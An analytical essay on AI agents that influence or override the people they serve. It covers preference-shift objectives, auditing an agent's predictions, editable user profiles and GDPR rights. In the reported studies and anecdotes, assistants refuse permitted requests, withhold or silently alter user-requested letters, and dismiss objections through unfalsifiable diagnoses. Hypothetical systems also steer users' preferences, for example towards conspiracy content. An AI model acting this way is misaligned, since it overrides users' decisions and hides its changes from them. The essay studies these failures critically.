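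Every *θ* has its own reward function, which scores actions in all circumstances, including actions the agent might take after the person has changed. The model can therefore represent someone's current view of how an agent should treat her after she has changed her mind.

In the main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob initially scores being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system then leaves him alone for a step, he returns to his original state. The totals over three steps are as follows.

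| What the system does | Judged by Bob as he is at each step | Judged by the original Bob | Judged by the converted Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows him conspiracy content every time | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | −300 | 300 |
| Leaves him alone every time | 30 | 30 | −300 |

A system that maximizes reward as Bob judges it at each moment will convert him, because two later scores of 100 outweigh the first score of −100. Over two steps it would leave him alone, because converting him would total 0 and leaving him alone would total 20.

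Adding the original Bob's scores to the converted Bob's assumes that 100 means the same to both of them, and the model provides no way to establish that. If the original Bob had scored the conversion at −1,000 to reflect how bad he thinks it is, the converted Bob could have raised his own scores to match, and the two could have kept escalating.

Maximising the total can even lead a system to influence a person when no version of her wants it. In another example, one version of a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and another scores them at 25 and 20. Both prefer inaction, but influence turns her into the second version, who scores everything higher, so the system keeps influencing her until the last step. An agent could likewise raise its total by making Mara easier to please, whatever it then did for her.

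Carroll and colleagues then give an example with the same scores and transitions as Bob's but a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to bother her. If it nudges her into exercising, she becomes energetic and is glad of the nudges, including those she'll get when she is tired again. Many people who think the system should leave Bob alone would think the trainer should nudge Diana. No rule based only on the scores and transitions can give both answers.

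### Eight objectives

The choice of objective determines which version of the person judges the agent. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, partly through a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the case, a man named Derek has no greater ambition than to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start, but he would hate being a poet once he became one.

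| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Bob, starting unconverted | Derek, starting ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Convert him, over three or more steps | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Convert him | Push him towards poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave him alone | Push him towards poetry |
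| Natural shifts | The person as he would have become without the agent | Leave him alone | Push him towards poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no induced shifts allowed | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Push him towards poetry |
| Privileged reward | One version chosen in advance | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
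| Unambiguous desirability | Every version he could become | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Of the eight objectives, final reward gives the agent the most freedom to influence the person who judges it. The objective is attractive because people often judge things better in hindsight. If Mara looks back in December on everything the agent did, she will know how the year went, but the agent will have had until then to influence her. With Bob, a single step is enough, because he would score his conversion at 100 if converted, but would score being left alone at only 10 if he were not.

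Under initial reward, January's Mara judges everything, so an agent gains nothing by making a later Mara easier to please. But it can lock her into January's preferences, as Charlie's therapy chatbot might do to him. Retraining the agent every few months may not help, because if it has kept her preferences the same, it will be retrained on those same preferences. This objective can also lead an agent to change someone. Derek initially wants to write poetry, so his assistant changes him to fit that wish, and he ends up wishing it hadn't.

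Using the idealized self is a form of privileged reward, in which one version of the person judges every action. Carroll and colleagues put Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition in this category, along with attempts to infer a person's preferences after correcting for bias. If somebody could write down the true judgments of Mara's idealized self, the agent could not improve its score by changing what the actual Mara says. But it might still change her if, for example, her idealized self valued a flat so highly that the agent made the actual Mara anxious about money to get her one. Somebody also has to choose which version of the person does the judging, and choosing the converted Bob would justify converting him.

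In practice, nobody can write those judgments down, so the agent estimates them and checks its estimate against what Mara says the next morning. If training rewards the agent when she confirms its verdict, its target changes from a fixed idealized self to a Mara whom it has had all night to influence. That is close to final reward. A designer could reduce this problem by freezing the agent's estimate before it acts, but then the agent couldn't learn from its mistakes about her.

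Myopic reward makes the agent optimize only one step ahead, which prevents influence that takes several steps to increase reward. It doesn't prevent clickbait, which gets attention immediately and disappoints people later. A longer horizon lets the agent account for that disappointment, but it also lets the agent gain reward from slow influence. Carroll and colleagues study a simple case with two versions of a person, the original and one the agent has influenced. They prove that if the influenced version gives a higher average score than the original ever could, an agent maximizing real-time reward over a long enough period will always choose to influence the person.

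Unambiguous desirability takes the opposite approach and lets every version of the person veto a policy. If EU_θ(π) is the total reward that version *θ* expects from policy π, the policy is acceptable only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every *θ*.

Among the acceptable policies, the agent picks one that it can't improve for one version of the principal without making it worse for another. This permits some influence. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and every version of Taylor thinks staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the agent may push Taylor towards either career. But in Bob's and Diana's cases, the only acceptable policy is to do nothing.

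For Mara, the result depends on what counts as inaction. If the agent doesn't act, she can buy the tickets on her phone, so that is the baseline here. Refusing to buy them fails the rule because Friday's Mara wants the weekend. Spending $45 more on refundable tickets fails if some version of her is sure she'll go and doesn't want to pay for the chance of a refund. Finding the same seats for $200 less passes. Telling her that the price excludes the hotel also passes, unless some version of her would rather not know. The rule is safe, but it settles very little about the conflict between her savings and the concert, which was the reason to consult her reflective wishes.

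### Penalizing induced shifts

A designer could allow influence but penalize the agent for it. In earlier work, Carroll and others used simulations of recommender systems to estimate induced preference shifts, in order to penalize those shifts. The constrained objective in the table is the extreme version, which forbids any policy that makes preferences develop differently than they would if the agent did nothing.

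Suppose Mara's agent can stay silent, show her how the weekend would affect her savings, or hide concert news for a month. Staying silent gains her nothing and leaves her preference for saving unchanged. Showing her the figures is worth $40 to her by the agent's estimate and shifts that preference by 10 points on some scale. Hiding the news seems to be worth $60 but shifts it by 40 points.

With no penalty, the agent hides the news. At $1 a point, it shows Mara the figures, because doing so has a net gain of $30, compared with $20 for hiding the news. At $5 a point, it stays silent, because the penalty for showing even the figures would exceed the gain. The penalty does what the designer wants only between about $0.67 and $4 a point, and nobody knows these numbers in advance. Above that range, the agent withholds useful information from Mara because it might change her mind.

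The penalty does not distinguish between a preference Mara changed because she learned something and one she changed because the agent withheld information from her. It also requires an estimate of how her preferences would have developed without the agent, which can't be observed after she has spent two years with it. Those preferences might not be better, since friends and advertisers would have influenced them too.

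### What separates help from steering

*Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) is a useful test because it supports people through major life decisions without giving advice. People first write down their thoughts on their own. A language model then sorts these into external considerations (such as facts and other people's needs), internal ones (such as feelings and values) and past experience, and counts the thoughts of each type and the details that support them. The agent asks about whatever the person has neglected, or asks her to say more about an undeveloped thought.

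If Mara wrote three thoughts about money and two supporting details, the external type would score 5. One remark about missing her friends would give the internal type 1, and past experience would score 0. The agent might then ask how similar weekends had turned out. If she said she was leaving something out on purpose, the agent should respect that.

In a trial with 128 people facing such decisions, half used this agent and half used a baseline agent with the same language model and broad goals but no explicit profile of their thoughts. People who used the profiling agent reported stronger support for reflecting on the decision as a whole, and their language combined different types of thinking more. With the baseline agent, people's reflections became more alike and leaned towards analytical language. Participants weren't asked to make a decision during the trial, so the results can't show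 whether either agent led to choices they later endorsed.

The baseline result matters because that agent was instructed to broaden people's thinking, not to make them all more analytical. For Mara, a conversation that kept returning to costs and reasons would probably favour saving, even if the agent only asked questions. The profiling agent also applies a standard, because it treats a neglected type of thought as something to explore. This default is reasonable, but a person who has thought only about money may have neglected her friends or may have already decided that they can wait.

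Disclosure is the simplest criterion for telling help from steering. If the agent tells Mara that it put her bank balance first because it expects her to regret the weekend, she can object or ask for a different order, which she couldn't do if the influence were hidden. But disclosure doesn't remove the influence. The agent that raised its accuracy to 85% did so by openly announcing its predictions, and a system could truthfully tell Bob that it was about to show him conspiracy content. Disclosure seems necessary for people to be able to challenge steering, but it isn't enough to make steering legitimate.

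Requiring access to opposing reasons is more demanding. The agent would have to let Mara see the best case for the weekend alongside the case against it before the tickets sell out. This rules out the selective summary and much of what could happen to Bob. But a formal right of access isn't enough if the opposing case is on the ninth screen at midnight. Equal space isn't always right either, because a false claim about a secret plot doesn't deserve as much room as the evidence against it. And Diana may already know every reason to exercise, so this criterion does little to settle whether her trainer should nudge her.

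One could instead ask whether the person's earlier self endorses the change. This protects Bob, whose original self rejects the conversion, though his later self would approve of it. But it also rules out the trainer nudging Diana while she is tired, and it allows pushing Derek into a life he will hate. It would also have trouble with ordinary learning. In January, Mara might not endorse caring less about a flat, but she could later come to care less for good reasons she hadn't yet encountered.

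A better version asks the earlier self to approve only the method of influence, not the result. In January, Mara could allow the agent to state prices and ask questions, but forbid it to filter her friends' messages or praise her for saving. Diana could agree to nudges when she hires the trainer, and Bob could welcome arguments but refuse a feed designed to hold his attention. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express such preferences about how one's preferences change, and suggest that adding them might help it represent legitimate influence and personal autonomy.

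A person can still be wrong to approve a method, so Derek would need a way to tell his assistant to stop once he found he hated writing poetry. Approval also counts for less if the agent has already influenced the person who gives it, so Mara's answer would be more reliable in her first week with the agent than after two years.

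## Auditing and contesting the agent's model of its principal

The agent has influenced Mara for two years, so it can't vouch for its model of her, and her agreement with the model is weak evidence that it is accurate. She needs records that could show the model is wrong and a way to make the agent act on a correction. Which records help depends on what is wrong with the model.

| What is wrong | Example | Record that exposes it | Who could notice |
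|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | The profile gives Mara's old salary | The entry, with its date and source | Mara, as soon as she reads it |
| An inferred value | "Buys tickets when she is lonely" | The observations behind the inference | Mara, or a friend who knows her well |
| The idealization | The agent predicts for a fully informed Mara, though she chose the next morning | A definition of the reflecting Mara, attached to each verdict | Mara, or anyone reading the log |
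| The probability | Only 55% of its "70%" predictions come true | Predictions paired with her later verdicts | Anyone with enough cases to count |
| Whose interests it serves | It predicts less regret when a seller pays its provider | Contracts, training aims and results across many users | An outside auditor or a regulator |

Mara can correct the salary in her record in a minute, but she would almost never detect the last fault, predictions skewed in the provider's favor, because nothing in her record would look odd. An auditor could detect it by setting up 200 test accounts with identical histories, half ordering tickets from a seller that pays the provider and half from one that doesn't. If the agent predicted regret less often for the paying seller, the auditor would have found the skew.

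One error can also cause another. If the agent has the wrong salary, it will predict too much regret, and an audit of its probabilities will show the error but not the cause. The log therefore has to include the evidence for each prediction. The method of Zhao and colleagues keeps part of this record by linking every inferred motive to the observations that support it. These links matter because the same observation can support different motives. In one of their examples, someone who juggles administrative tasks seems to be overcommitting herself if the model groups this with volunteering for extra lab work, but procrastinating if the model groups it with her unfinished priorities. Mara could follow the links from "lonely" to her quiet calendar and reply that she never puts plans with friends in it.

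### A sealed prediction

To make its 70% estimate auditable, the agent creates a log entry before acting on Friday's order. The entry records Mara's exact words, the version of her whose verdict the agent is predicting, the probability, and the purchases and features it used. The agent then seals the entry so that Mara can't see the prediction and the agent can't revise it.

The agent can seal an entry with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes if a single character changes. It first adds a long random number to the entry, so that nobody can find the prediction by hashing likely ones, and then sends Mara the code. When she opens the entry later, she can check that it produces the same code. She could also have the agent send the entry to a friend who agrees not to read it before noon.

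The agent then carries out the order, preferably with refundable tickets. If the seller allows free overnight reservations, it can reserve the seats instead, so that Mara judges the weekend before she owns the tickets. On Saturday morning, she reads her own messages without a summary from the agent. At 9 am, a form with fixed wording asks whether she wants to keep the tickets and whether she would have wanted the agent to refuse. She opens the sealed entry only after answering.

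The agent must not choose which nights to audit, because it could pick the easy ones. It also can't audit only the orders it carries out. If it normally holds orders it expects Mara to regret, it has to let a random share of them through, perhaps one in five. Otherwise nobody would learn what she would have thought of those purchases. Sealing the prediction keeps it from affecting her answer, though it can't undo two years of influence.

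To score calibration, the auditor groups similar predictions and counts how many came true. Suppose only 55% of the predictions the agent made with 70% confidence came true. An override is then unjustified even at the 0.56 threshold, which excludes the cost to Mara of the refusal itself. With the losses used earlier, refusing costs her $225 on average (0.45 × 500), compared with $220 for obeying (0.55 × 400). If she would also pay $200 to avoid a refusal, the average cost of refusing rises to $425.

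A common overall measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting a rejection as 1 and an endorsement as 0. Lower scores are better. An agent that always says 70% and is right 55% of the time scores 0.27 (0.55 × 0.3² + 0.45 × 0.7²). An agent that said 50% every time would score 0.25, so it would inform Mara better even though it made no attempt to predict her answer.

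### How many cases an audit needs

Small audits can mislead because the observed success rate varies by chance. If an agent's true success rate is *p*, the rate observed over *n* cases typically differs from it by about one standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a true rate of 70%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points with 20 cases and about 6.5 with 50.

A perfectly calibrated agent would get 11 or fewer of 20 "70%" predictions right about 11% of the time, so a score of 55% on 20 cases should worry Mara but doesn't prove much. With 50 cases, the agent would get 27 or fewer right only about 1% of the time. If the agent gets 14 of 20 right, its true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 90%, so this score doesn't show that the rate is above 0.56 or above the 0.78 threshold that includes the downside of a refusal.

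Mara makes about ten unplanned late-night purchases of more than $100 a year. She would need two years to collect 20 cases and five years to collect 50, even if the agent said 70% every time. By then, both she and the agent's underlying model may have changed.

Pooling data from many users would provide more cases, but large errors for different users could cancel out in the average. If the agent predicts a 70% chance of rejection for every purchase, and half its users reject 85% of their purchases while the other half reject 55%, it looks perfectly calibrated in the pooled data but is off by 15 percentage points for every user. Auditing many small purchases has a similar weakness, because an agent that predicts well whether Mara will return a T-shirt may predict poorly whether she would regret leaving her job.

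Nobody can audit an agent's predictions about rare, grave decisions by counting how often they were right, because there are too few cases. Mara may change careers three times in her life and decide about major surgery once. A good record on concert tickets doesn't justify letting the agent step in on such decisions, though the temptation is strongest there because a mistake would do her so much harm. The agent would need another basis for stepping in, such as a fact that somebody else can check or an advance instruction whose trigger Mara can check herself.

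### Profiles that a person can read and edit

Mara doesn't have to wait for an audit if she can read and correct the agent's model of her. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing the long lists of numbers that recommender systems usually store about people with a plain-language profile. The profile should be "short and clear enough for someone to review and edit directly".

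In their invented example, a system infers from a woman's ratings that she likes beer events, and recommends a Heineken brewery tour and tennis at Wimbledon. She edits her profile to say that she brews her own beer and dislikes all sports except motor sports. The system then suggests a small brewery and drops the tennis. She can also add aspirations that her past behaviour doesn't show. This matters to Mara because her purchases reflect her interest in concerts more than any wish for a flat.

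Radlinski and colleagues require the system to rely on the profile alone. Without that rule, Mara might delete "wants to cut back on going out" and see no change in the agent's predictions, because it still infers that wish from her purchases. She can test for this by editing one line and asking for the prediction again. If the agent estimates a 70% chance of regret both with and without her savings goal, either the goal doesn't affect the estimate or the agent isn't using the profile.

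A longer profile can be more accurate, but fewer people will read it carefully. Short profiles omit things systematically. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) builds profiles from people's reviews and acknowledges that they miss preferences people seldom mention. Because most of the reviews were favourable, the vast majority of the profiles contained only likes. A profile of Mara built this way would include her favourite bands but probably not how much she hates being refused, which she has rarely had reason to mention.

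*SteerEval* (2026) reports that most studies find recommenders with readable profiles about as accurate as existing systems. But a recommender only has to rank items, while an agent that predicts regret also has to determine when a preference applies. Feng and colleagues found that models often use stored preferences where they don't apply. The agent can therefore reach a wrong verdict even if every line in the profile is true, so Mara needs to see which lines it used as well as their content.

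### Reading a language model's internal picture of its user

A language model can also infer things about its user that appear in no written profile. Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *What Kind of User Are You?*, found directions in the internal activity of several open-weight chatbots that correspond to such inferences. An earlier system called TalkTuner had a dashboard where people could see and change a chatbot's inferences about them. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) reports that TalkTuner improved people's ratings of transparency and of their experience.

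*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer way to read and edit a model's picture of its user. The researchers asked a model multiple-choice questions about the person in a conversation, covering 13 attributes such as education and trust in AI. They then trained a small component to compress the model's internal state into 128 numbers that would let a second copy of the model give the same answers without seeing the conversation. Changing those numbers changes the model's picture of the user. In one illustration, changing the inferred income from middle to low made the model's travel suggestions cheaper.

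Editing one attribute can also change others. In one of the three models tested, edits changed the model's answers about the target attribute 78% of the time, but also changed its answers about other attributes 37% of the time. If Mara corrected her income on such a dashboard, she might unknowingly change what the model assumed about her education.

A dashboard could also show the model's beliefs about its user inaccurately. Holmov and colleagues trained one set of readers on prompts that explicitly stated the user's attributes. These readers scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 at identifying the model's beliefs on similar prompts, but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Readers trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on them. A designer who tested a dashboard only with users who state their age and job would be far too confident in it.

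Even an accurate dashboard shows only what the model has inferred about its user, not whether the inference is correct. Mara would have to check that herself. The 13 attributes also don't include whether she would regret a concert. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) reviews existing tools for inspecting models' internal states and finds that most serve expert auditors and few serve ordinary users. For now, these dashboards are more useful for checking a provider's written profiles than for settling a user's dispute with an agent.

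### Memory controls in current products

ChatGPT now keeps the kind of written user profile that Radlinski and colleagues proposed. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes a prose summary, sorted into categories such as work and travel, that ChatGPT updates in the background. Users can tell it "Make a correction" or "Don't mention this again". The article reports that the system's score for keeping memories up to date rose from 52.2% to 75.1% in a year, which still leaves many out of date. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* adds that the memory sources feature shows what ChatGPT used to personalize an answer and lets users edit or delete it.

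These controls have gaps. Komando (2026) warns in *How to see and delete what ChatGPT remembers about you* that the summary may not show everything ChatGPT remembers from past chats. An instruction not to mention something also sounds weaker than an instruction not to use it. If Mara's agent stopped mentioning her January goal but still counted it in the 70%, she would lose the chance to object.

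Removing a fact from ChatGPT's memory can take several steps. According to OpenAI, deleting a chat doesn't remove a memory saved from it, and turning saved memories off doesn't delete those already saved. Turning off the use of past chats schedules what ChatGPT learned from them for deletion within 30 days, but the chats remain. Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion* explains that ChatGPT can form new memories from old chats if the user turns memory back on, so anyone who wants to remove a fact as fully as possible must also delete the chats, files and connected-app content it came from. Mara might have to delete two years of messages to remove one wrong inference. It would be better for the agent to keep the messages and store a note that she disputes the inference, so that it doesn't make it again.

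### When the user changes direction

Correcting a profile takes time, and Mara may want to act before the correction is finished. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) studied what happens when a user's new instruction conflicts with the profile an assistant has built of her.

Six models each held ten-round conversations with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee named Alex. In most conversations, the executive defended the removal, sometimes with doubts, and then asked for an email offering Alex his job back. In the rest, he came to regret it, and then asked for an announcement ruling out Alex's return. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the requested message in only 4 of 45 runs, while GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45. Yang also tested five of the models without any earlier conversation, and they wrote the message every time, so the history caused the resistance.

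Models that complied delivered 197 messages, 71 of which contained changes nobody had requested, mostly apologies and other conciliatory language. In a second scenario, a founder talked through taking a company public, decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses conveyed the decision faithfully, while 45 withheld the email and 36 replaced the decision with something else, such as a delay.

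Yang then tested how such responses affect people, using a scripted assistant and 360 participants. Each participant wrote a letter with the assistant supporting a startup investment. Sixteen days later in the story, they learned that the lead investor had pulled out $6,000, decided to withdraw, and asked for a cancellation letter. When the assistant obeyed, 88% sent the letter. When it gave them a letter that kept the investment pending, without telling them, 75% sent it. Eleven of the 45 who sent it later said they wanted to cancel. On average, participants given the altered letter did not think the assistant had questioned their decision any more than participants whose assistant had obeyed.

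In other versions, the assistant openly questioned the decision or asked permission to give its view. Participants could then repeat the instruction and get the right letter immediately, but only 47% to 61% sent that letter. Some may have reconsidered for good reasons. Even with the obedient assistant, 43% ended up wanting to keep the investment pending. Many of these decisions were therefore unsettled. The study covers one invented scenario with no real money at stake, and it tests one long conversation rather than years of memory.

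The drop affects the earlier estimate that asking Mara costs her $160 on average, because that estimate assumed a question stops only purchases she would regret. If a question also put her off a quarter of the purchases she would have endorsed, asking would cost another $37.50 (0.3 × 0.25 × 500), or $197.50 in total. That is still much less than the $280 cost of obeying, but it is a reason to ask only when the stakes are high.

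Yang concludes that a user should be able to depart from an assistant's picture of them without correcting it first, and that the assistant should disclose any material change to what the user asked for. If Mara tells the agent to buy the full weekend, she shouldn't first have to persuade it that she has changed. If it books the $380 Saturday plan instead, it should tell her and get her approval before it pays.

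### When every objection confirms the diagnosis

Suppose the agent tells Mara that she is ordering the weekend out of weakness of will, and nothing she says can count against that claim. If she denies it, the agent replies that people in the grip of an impulse usually deny it. If she explains that she has thought about the money, the agent says that she doesn't yet know how December will feel.

Some users report something close to this. In one account that Yang collected, a user asked an assistant for one more image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, diagnosed procrastination and refused to help. In other accounts, assistants interpreted repeated questions as anxious avoidance. These accounts come from a search for complaints, so they don't show how common the behaviour is. A diagnosis of procrastination is hard to contest, because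 arguing with the assistant looks like more procrastination.

An agent has some reason to doubt what its principal says about herself. Zhao and colleagues built their method partly because people struggle to put their motives into words, and they value conclusions that users had not reached themselves. Someone in a manic episode may sincerely deny being ill. But an agent that assumes its principal lacks insight can attribute any disagreement to that lack of insight, even when she is right.

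Under Bayes' rule, her objection might then count for almost nothing. Suppose the agent thinks Mara would object to its diagnosis 90% of the time if the order were a lapse and 95% of the time if she really wanted the weekend. Her objection multiplies the odds of a lapse by 0.90/0.95, which lowers the agent's estimate from 70% to 69%. If she gives in, the odds double and the estimate rises to 82%. This reasoning is consistent, but the agent would break the rules of probability if it became surer of a lapse whichever way she replied, because her possible replies can't all be evidence for the same conclusion.

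The agent should therefore state beforehand what would change its estimate. For the order on Friday, it might log that the chance of a lapse falls below 40% if Mara can name the full price, knows how the weekend would affect her savings and still thinks she should go. If the agent can't name any reply that would lower its estimate much, its diagnosis doesn't depend on what she says, and she has no reason to defer to it.

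The agent also has to stick to one diagnosis, which it can test by telling Mara the missing fact or asking what she now thinks she should do. If it first blames weakness of will, then ignorance, then some deeper failure to understand herself, it is replacing the Mara of the next morning with increasingly distant, idealized versions of her. The log would show this, because the agent records which version of her it is predicting with each verdict.

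### Letting an objection take effect

Mara's objection should take effect even if the agent disagrees. The agent should carry out her order and stop using the inference she disputes. It can record its disagreement so that an auditor can later check who was right.

On the earlier figures, this rule costs Mara less than letting the agent decide. Suppose she objects to 100 planned refusals and would have regretted 55 of the purchases. If her objections prevail, she loses $22,000 (55 × $400). If the agent prevails, she loses $42,500, made up of $22,500 from the purchases she would have endorsed (45 × $500) and $20,000 from the refusals. If she would have regretted 70 of the purchases, as the agent predicted, she would lose $28,000 under this rule and $35,000 if the agent decided. A much better predictor could reverse the result, but audits would first have to confirm its accuracy.

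The rule does not cancel a delay that Mara imposed on herself in an advance instruction, but if she objects, the agent still could not extend that delay on the basis of its 70% estimate.

Fraud is a harder case. A caller may have persuaded Mara that her bank needs a payment tonight and told her to dismiss any warnings. If her objection takes effect at once, she loses the money. But the agent's claim is about who owns the receiving account, which her bank can check without judging her character. She could therefore agree in January to let the agent hold a suspected fraudulent payment for up to 30 minutes while the bank checks. A claim that she is too excited to judge a concert shouldn't justify a hold, since only the agent's model of her supports it.

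Under this rule, Mara might remove an accurate inference because it embarrasses her, and the agent's predictions would get worse. That seems acceptable, since she is the one affected and later audits would show the decline. A more serious problem is that she can object only to what she notices. Yang's participants could have asked for a correct letter, but most sent the altered one. For a right to object to work, the agent therefore needs to tell her clearly what it has changed.

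### Who should check the agent

Mara can't notice everything, so other people or systems may have to help.

| Checker | Independence | Access | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | No stake in the provider's profits, but the agent has influenced her | Her own memory and the log | She reveals nothing new |
| A friend she chooses | Free of the provider, though the friend may want her at the concert | Whatever she shows them, plus years of knowing her | The friend learns what she spends and regrets |
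| A second agent | Weak if it runs on the same model or comes from the same company | The whole log, at any hour | Another company may get a copy of her records |
| An outside auditor | Good, unless the provider chooses and pays it | Test accounts and scores from many users | It can work without reading her messages |
| A regulator | Free of the provider, but exposed to political pressure | Power to demand contracts and training aims | It can work from samples, though the state may see some records |

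A second agent is the only checker in the table that could answer within seconds at 11.40 pm, but it may repeat the first one's mistakes. If two checkers each miss 30% of faults, 9% get past both when their errors are independent, but 30% do when they have the same blind spots. In Basu's pilot, treatment advice depended more on the choice of model than on the patient's stated values, which is a reason to use a different underlying model for the second agent. A friend who knows why Mara went to the last concert may catch more faults than a second agent would, even without having seen her purchase history.

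Any checker could also be wrong, so they need checking too. Checkers can test each other, which avoids adding an endless series of higher levels. For example, an auditor could plant ten false entries in test profiles and count how many a second agent finds. Checkers could also publish their methods so that rivals can repeat the work.

The regress matters less if checkers only inform Mara and don't decide for her. Someone has to make the final decision about the $900, and she can make it without anyone first certifying that her judgment is perfect. If a provider wants its agent to make the final decision, the regress becomes a serious problem, because the agent's authority would depend on a chain of checkers that Mara may not have chosen.

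### Data-protection rights

If Mara lived in the European Union, she could use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to demand some of these records. Article 15 gives people access to the personal data an organization holds about them. Article 16 lets them correct inaccurate data and complete incomplete data, including by adding their own statement. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are allowed if, for example, the person explicitly consents, but that person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

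In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

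This kind of explanation would help Mara. The provider might have to tell her how her past regrets, her savings goal and the plan with friends each affected the 70% figure. But it could argue that turning down a concert isn't significant enough for Article 22 to apply. That argument would be weaker if the agent controlled most of her spending, or had refused to pay for a course she needed for work.

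It is less clear whether she could correct the 70% itself. In *Nowak* (2017), an Irish trainee accountant who had failed an exam asked to see his script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, since personal data can include opinions and assessments. But he could not use the right of correction to fix his wrong answers, because they accurately recorded what he knew at the time. He could object if, for example, someone had mixed up the scripts.

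A provider could similarly argue that the 70% is accurate because the model calculated it. Mara could reply that the figure is meant to predict her, so it is accurate only if it does so correctly. An earlier judgment, from 2014, supports the provider. The Court held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data and that the right of access could not be used to check it. Some legal scholars therefore want a separate right to challenge unreasonable inferences. Mara's reply seems stronger where an inference is meant to describe her, but one endorsed purchase wouldn't show that 70% was wrong. She would need a series of audited predictions, so she has a legal reason to keep a record of them.

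She could more easily correct the facts behind the estimate, such as her salary, and add a statement that she buys tickets because she loves the band, though this would help only if the agent took it into account. Providers normally have a month to answer such requests, and can take two more in complex cases. The law could therefore help Mara correct her profile before next October, but on Friday night she would have to rely on the objection built into the agent.
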